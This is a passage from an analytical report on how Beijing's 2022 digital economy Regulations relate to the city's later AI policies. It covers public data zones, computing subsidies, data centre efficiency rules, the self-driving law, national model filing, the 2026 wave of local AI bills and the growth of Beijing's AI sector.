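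Several proposed changes should help AI companies that buy from an operator. The city would choose operators through tenders or other competitive procedures. Operators could not build more products from the data products they have already delivered, which would stop them from competing with their own customers. Prices for commercial use would follow government guidance, whereas the 2023 draft had encouraged zones to explore market pricing.

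### Little evidence of results

Published research on the zones is mostly about finance. In *公共数据授权运营多边平台运营机制研究*, 迪莉娅 (2024), a researcher at Yanshan University, compared Beijing's finance zone with a similar platform in Chengdu. Both relied on state-owned companies and tried to let users work with data without seeing it. 迪莉娅 recommended better standardisation by the bodies that supply the data and more openness about what the platforms hold. Developers would need to know what data is available before deciding whether to apply. In December 2025 Chen Ronghui, a national data official, told People's Daily's overseas edition that authorised operation was still at a starting stage (邱, 2025).

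The exchange at least has baseline figures. By September 2022, when the Regulations were still awaiting their second reading, its platform had 333 participating entities, 1,253 platforms and data products, 1,774 trading agreements and 773 million transactions, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's Digital Economy Sees over CNY 800 Billion of Value Added* (2022). That is more than 430,000 transactions per agreement. Most must have been automated queries, such as checks on a single record, so the total does not measure how much training data was traded.

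The city's review of its progress in 2025, Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's Value Added in Digital Economy Exceeds 2.4 Trillion Yuan in 2025* (2026), gives the number of 5G base stations, smart factories and internet hospitals, but not the exchange's trading total or the number of public data zones. Without comparable later figures, nobody outside the exchange can tell whether Article 22 has increased trade.

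The exchange has meanwhile changed owners. In September 2025 the city launched Beijing Data Group, a state-owned company with 3 billion yuan in registered capital, and 黃 (2025) reported that it would absorb the exchange and a financial data company. The group also plans to build a platform for the authorised operation of public data. It may therefore help produce data products while owning the exchange that must check their sources under Article 22. The Regulations do not address this conflict of interest.

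Official training datasets are equally hard to identify. GDN Online (2026), citing Xinhua, reports that China had more than 126,000 "high-quality datasets" by August 2026, totalling over 1,815 petabytes. Beijing's plan for 2026 to 2030 promises such datasets for industry but lists none. It also proposes wider use of an AI "data sandbox" (a controlled setting for trying out data) and a platform that combines data, computing and models. The city and its districts also issue data vouchers to support AI companies, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Value Added in Beijing's Digital Economy Sector Grows by 7.8 Percent* (2026).

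For medical data, the plan is to explore opening de-identified public health datasets to Beijing's universities and research institutes. The company with the lung model is neither, so it would probably need an academic partner to use the data.

The law on spatial data has advanced further. In September 2026 the Standing Committee passed a 66-article law on mapping and geographic information, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Xinhua reported on 13 September 2026 that the city will speed up work on a public data zone for spatial and time-based data, combining basic maps, satellite images and three-dimensional models with data from other fields. The city will also create a fast review for self-driving maps, and companies that collect data for navigation maps will have to file their projects with the authorities. Developers of self-driving systems stand to gain most. Article 19 had already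 named spatial data as a field for a zone in 2022, but a second law was needed to settle these details.

The 2026 plan also calls for a general data law for Beijing. Such a law could name the data administration as the responsible agency and specify whether a hospital's scans are public data.

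## Beijing's AI measures since 2023 and their link to the law

The economy bureau's draft rules on public data zones cited the Regulations as a legal basis. Beijing's main AI policies do not, although many of them cover the same subjects. They are based on national AI policy and the city's own AI plans, and the city would probably have issued most of them in much the same form without the Regulations.

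### Computing, models and subsidies

The first measures came five months after the Regulations took effect. On 30 May 2023, at the close of the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference, Beijing announced a plan to become an AI innovation hub by 2025 and a set of measures on general-purpose AI (China Daily, *Beijing to establish AI innovation hub by 2025*, 2023). The English version of the measures has 21 items (Beijing Municipal Government, 2023). The city would work with cloud companies to supply computing capacity, build new public computing centres and manage capacity from several clouds on one platform. It would also collect Chinese-language training data, set up services for evaluating models, and support uses in medicine, finance, self-driving and government.

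The timing of Beijing's AI measures suggests that national politics influenced them more than the Regulations did. Heide, in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, notes that some of China's most senior policymakers signalled a new interest in general AI in late April 2023. The measures followed about a month later.

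The economy bureau also runs a scheme of computing vouchers, first planned for 2023 to 2025. A company rents AI computing from a supplier it has no ties to, and the city subsidises the cost. The 2025 rules set minimums that few start-ups could have met. A company training a large model or offering models as an online service needed a project with at least 80 million yuan of rented computing. The online services also had to handle a trillion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write). For developers of general-purpose agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, the minimum was 20 million yuan. The 2026 rules also cover research institutes, open-source projects and newly registered models.

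In April 2024 the economy bureau and the city's telecoms regulator issued a computing infrastructure plan for 2024 to 2027. Article 12 gives no figures, but the plan called for Beijing to have 45,000 P of AI computing capacity by 2025 (one P is 10^15 operations per second). It also called for the city to be able to build AI computing centres entirely with technology under Chinese control by 2027.

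The plan also limited power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the amount that reaches its computers. A PUE of 1 would mean that no electricity goes to cooling or other overheads. Existing data centres were to reduce their PUE to 1.35 or less, and new AI centres were generally to have a PUE of 1.25 or less.

Article 12 caps data centres but also calls for AI clusters, and Beijing reconciles the two through a follow-up plan for existing data centres. Owners of inefficient sites can get up to 1,200 yuan for each tonne of coal equivalent they save through renovation, or support for turning the site into an AI computing centre, but not both. Beijing is therefore replacing some of its ordinary capacity with AI capacity.

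In July 2024, the city's development and reform commission, economy bureau and science and technology commission issued the *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote "AI+" (2024-2025)* (Beijing Municipal Commission of Development and Reform, 2024), which dealt with putting models to use. The plan set up flagship projects in robotics, education, health care, culture and transport. By the end of 2025 the city wanted three to five foundation models, 100 industry-specific models and 1,000 success stories. Teams would compete for the main projects, and the city would pay part of the investment, up to 50 million yuan.

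In April 2025 the economy bureau issued eight measures for software companies, with up to 30 million yuan in support for those that qualify (Beijing Municipal Government, *Beijing Unveils Eight Measures to Boost AI's Support for Real Economy*, 2025). They are probably the "AI software eight" (人工智能"软八条") that Xinhua described in July 2026 as a national first. The 2025 voucher rules cite the same plan for its support of online model services and agents, so the two schemes reinforce each other.

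Two plans followed in 2026. The first, announced on 5 January, has nine groups of actions and aims to raise the core AI industry's output above 1 trillion yuan within two years, according to 王 (2026) in China City News. The second, a May plan on application scenarios, calls for at least 100 city-level demonstration scenarios and 15 of national importance by 2028.

The digital economy plan for 2026 to 2030, issued in September 2026, includes computing clusters of 100,000 chips and a corridor of very large computing sites reaching into Hebei, Tianjin, Inner Mongolia and Shanxi. New AI computing centres are to run entirely on green electricity. The plan also promotes "token factories", which would produce, measure and price the output of AI models much as utilities do electricity.

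### What the policies cite

| Document | Closest articles of the Regulations | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI measures, May 2023 | 12, 13, 27 | The city's AI hub plan for 2023 to 2025 |
| Data centre plan, 2024 | 12 | The city's computing infrastructure plan |
| "AI Plus" plan, July 2024 | 27, 42, 52 | National "AI Plus" policy, the hub plan and the May 2023 measures |
| Voucher rules, 2025 | 12, 52 | Five city plans on industry, AI, software and computing |
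| Scenario plan, May 2026 | 42 | A 2025 opinion from the State Council's general office |
| Digital economy plan, September 2026 | 12, 23 and others | The city's general five-year plan |

None of these documents cites the Regulations as its basis, not even the scenario plan. Article 42 had required public bodies to open scenarios since January 2023, but the city drew up the plan to carry out a national opinion issued almost three years later.

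At least one local document mentions the law alongside the AI policies. In 2024, officials in Beijing's sub-centre, an administrative district in the east of the city, drafted subsidy rules for digital companies. Their drafting note lists eight city documents that the rules follow, starting with the Regulations and including the voucher scheme and the "AI Plus" plan. The note does not connect the Regulations to any particular subsidy. In 2025, the sub-centre published a draft specifically on AI, which opened by citing the State Council's "AI Plus" opinion and two city AI plans, but not the Regulations.

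Citations of the Regulations are an imperfect measure of their influence. A subsidy needs a budget but no enabling law, so officials have little reason to cite one, but they have good reason to cite policies whose targets they must meet. The State Council's "AI Plus" opinion, for example, sets a target of more than 70 percent adoption of agents and new smart devices by 2027. The Regulations could still have helped a department argue for money or land, and such arguments rarely appear in public records.

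The law's clearest contribution was to give the economy bureau a coordinating role, but this role is also less visible in AI than expected. The bureau issued or co-issued many of these policies, but it was already the city's industry department and may have done so without the law. The "AI Plus" plan operates under a separate citywide mechanism for coordinating AI, and the development and reform commission is listed first among the plan's issuers.

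### Self-driving cars, from a clause to a full law

Self-driving vehicles are the best test of whether a supportive clause can lead to a stronger law. Article 27 supported trials from January 2023, and on 31 December 2024 the Standing Committee adopted a 48-article law on them, *北京市自动驾驶汽车条例* (2024), which took effect on 1 April 2025.

The new law sets out a procedure, whereas Article 27 offered only encouragement. A company that wants to run robotaxis first applies to the economy bureau for road tests. The bureau reviews the application and chooses the test area and roads, and the police issue temporary plates. If the tests go well, the company can apply to carry passengers or goods in a demonstration. It then needs a safety assessment by an expert panel or an approved laboratory. Finally, it must get a permit from the transport department for a pilot service, which requires trained safety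 staff, an emergency plan and the ability to pay for harm.

A company that runs a pilot without permission forfeits its illegal earnings and may be fined 30,000 to 100,000 yuan. One that neglects maintenance or safety staffing, and ignores an order to correct this, faces a fine of 10,000 to 30,000 yuan. These fines are small for a carmaker, which would be hurt more by losing the pilot, as can happen if poor maintenance has serious consequences.

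The law does not name the Regulations, and its Article 1 refers only to relevant laws and administrative regulations. This is weak evidence against a link, because both texts have the same rank and neither needs the other's authority. The explanatory note to the June 2024 draft is more informative. It traces the law to the demonstration zone that Beijing began in September 2020, where 31 companies had received test licences and driven over 28 million kilometres. It also mentions national pilot schemes and the "global benchmark city" goal, but not Article 27 of the Regulations. *Autonomous Vehicles Regulation in Beijing* (Yu, Zhu and Zheng, 2024) dates the city's policy on autonomous vehicles to 2015 and argues that local law could fill a gap while national legislation remained premature.

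Article 27 and the self-driving law therefore both seem to come from an older policy. Article 27 may have helped keep the subject on the agenda, but the demonstration zone gave the drafters the experience to write specific rules. The draft of the self-driving law had 38 articles and no chapter on liability. The Standing Committee's final version includes a liability chapter, so the city is willing to attach penalties to a law on AI technology when it thinks the risks justify them.

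Beijing has not followed up on other parts of Article 27 in the same way. The self-driving law leaves delivery robots to separate rules. The "AI Plus" plan mentions new forms of supervision for medical AI but sets out no procedure.

### Binding rules for AI services are national

Companies that launch a chatbot in Beijing must follow national rules that are not derived from the Regulations. The most important are the interim measures on generative AI services, in force since August 2023. Providers whose services could sway public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, a procedure known as model filing (备案). Other national rules cover ethics reviews and AI that imitates human companions.

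The city mainly helps companies to comply. In its May 2023 measures, it promised guidance on security assessments and algorithm filing. The sub-centre's 2025 draft offered up to 1 million yuan for completing the national filing of a generative AI service that was also in successful use. The 2026 voucher rules also cover models filed since 1 January.

Beijing has more authority over AI in its own offices. A separate city plan published on 30 September 2026 continues filing reviews, security assessments and secrecy checks for large models used in government. It also calls for a system to supervise the safety of AI content and for tighter security around AI agents. These are plans for future rules and do not yet place any new duty on private companies.

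### The 2026 wave of local AI bills

Other places are now writing their own AI laws. 瞭望 (Outlook) reported that by mid-October 2026, Jiangsu province and the cities of Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi and Xiamen had bills at first reading. Guangzhou's was heading for a third reading, while Guangdong province and Hangzhou had put drafts out for comment. All are still promotion laws by title. Much of Nanjing's 62-article bill, for instance, concerns computing, help for one-person companies and public purchasing of AI products.

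The bills go well beyond Beijing's 2022 regulations in how they address risk. They keep the tiered checks of the Shenzhen and Shanghai laws but grade risk mainly by how people use a system. The same model might face few checks when used to write advertisements and many more when used to help decide who gets a loan. Nanjing and Hangzhou would let companies try, within set limits, products whose risks are still unclear.

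Jiangsu's bill has the strongest rule on explaining algorithms. It covers decisions in fields such as public administration, health care, finance and justice that may affect a person's rights or the public interest. If the person concerned asks, the provider of the AI service must give an easily understood explanation. Hangzhou's draft instead requires providers to assess how fair and explainable their algorithms are, and to tell users about the basic principles and limits. Jiangsu's version would be more useful to someone refused a loan, though providers may struggle to explain a large model's decision accurately in simple terms.

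Hangzhou also wants to stop employers from using AI as a pretext for malicious layoffs or for avoiding their duties to workers. However, experts and local drafters told Outlook that major questions such as liability for harm and citizens' rights still need national legislation.

Beijing, which is not among the places Outlook lists, promises in its September 2026 digital economy plan to "advance" local legislation on AI, along with the general data law. The plan also mentions the public's right to know about algorithmic decisions and to appeal against them, which could become a rule like Jiangsu's. It gives no date or draft, and the Standing Committee's agendas for July, September and November 2026 included no bills on AI.

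On 3 November 2026, the national planning agency said it would speed up work on a basic, comprehensive AI law, Beijing Daily reported. Beijing may therefore have good reason to wait, since a city that legislates first might have to amend its law soon afterwards.

### Growth, and what caused it

Beijing's AI sector has grown quickly since 2022. By July 2026 the city had 82,000 P of AI computing capacity, according to Xinhua, well above the 45,000 P planned for 2025. China Daily (2026) reported that in January 2026 officials set a target of about 200,000 P of total computing capacity by 2027, partly through clusters in neighbouring Hebei and Tianjin.

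The number of filed models rose from 183 in late 2025 (China Daily, 2025) to 254 in July 2026 and 319 by 24 September, the most of any Chinese city. This number is a poor measure of how good or widely used the models are, because it is a running total and new filings are now rewarded with public money.

Beijing's core AI industry was worth about 450 billion yuan in 2025, roughly 40 percent of the national total. To reach 1 trillion yuan in two years, it would have to grow by nearly 50 percent a year. In the first half of 2025 it grew by 25.3 percent.

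The digital economy's share of Beijing's output rose from 41.6 percent in 2022 to 46.4 percent in 2025, an increase of 4.8 percentage points. The 2022 figure comes from the mayor's report of January 2024, as cited in Ximalaya's *Beijing aims to be exemplar of digital economy*. Xinhua reported 42.7 percent when the law passed, but that figure covered only the first three quarters of 2022, so the full-year figure is a fairer basis for comparison.

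The September 2026 plan has 12 targets for 2030. Besides the 50 percent share of output, they include two for computing:

- Each kilowatt-hour should produce 20 million tokens, up from 5 million in 2025.
- The PUE of existing data centres should fall from 1.40 to below 1.35.

The PUE target is the only one of the 12 that the plan marks as binding. It also seems to be late, because the 2024 plan called for an average below 1.35 by 2027. The token target is easier to meet than it looks. Small models use much less electricity per token than large ones, so Beijing could meet the target partly by shifting work to smaller models.

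This growth does not show that the Regulations worked. Demand for AI rose sharply worldwide after ChatGPT, and national policy promoted AI in every province. By January 2024, only a year after the Regulations took effect, Beijing already had about half of the generative models available to the public in China, so its lead almost certainly came from companies and research institutes that were there before the Regulations. Beijing had no dedicated AI law, yet it had more filed models than Shenzhen or Shanghai, which had both passed one in 2022. A city can therefore lead without such a law, though this does not prove that these laws are useless.

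Following individual articles would provide better evidence. A review could count the outside companies that used publicly funded facilities under Article 13, or the first versions of software that public bodies bought under Article 52. Shenzhen's legislature has inspected how the city's AI law works in practice. According to Outlook, it found that departments had tended to publish lists of scenarios without doing enough to put the technology to use, and the city took up its recommendations in later policy. Beijing's self-driving law requires the economy bureau to publish a similar evaluation every year, covering the effects on traffic and industry.

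The Standing Committee's agendas for July, September and November 2026 list no similar review of the Regulations. In November the committee began amending 14 local laws in a single package, but Beijing Daily's report names only the one on air pollution.
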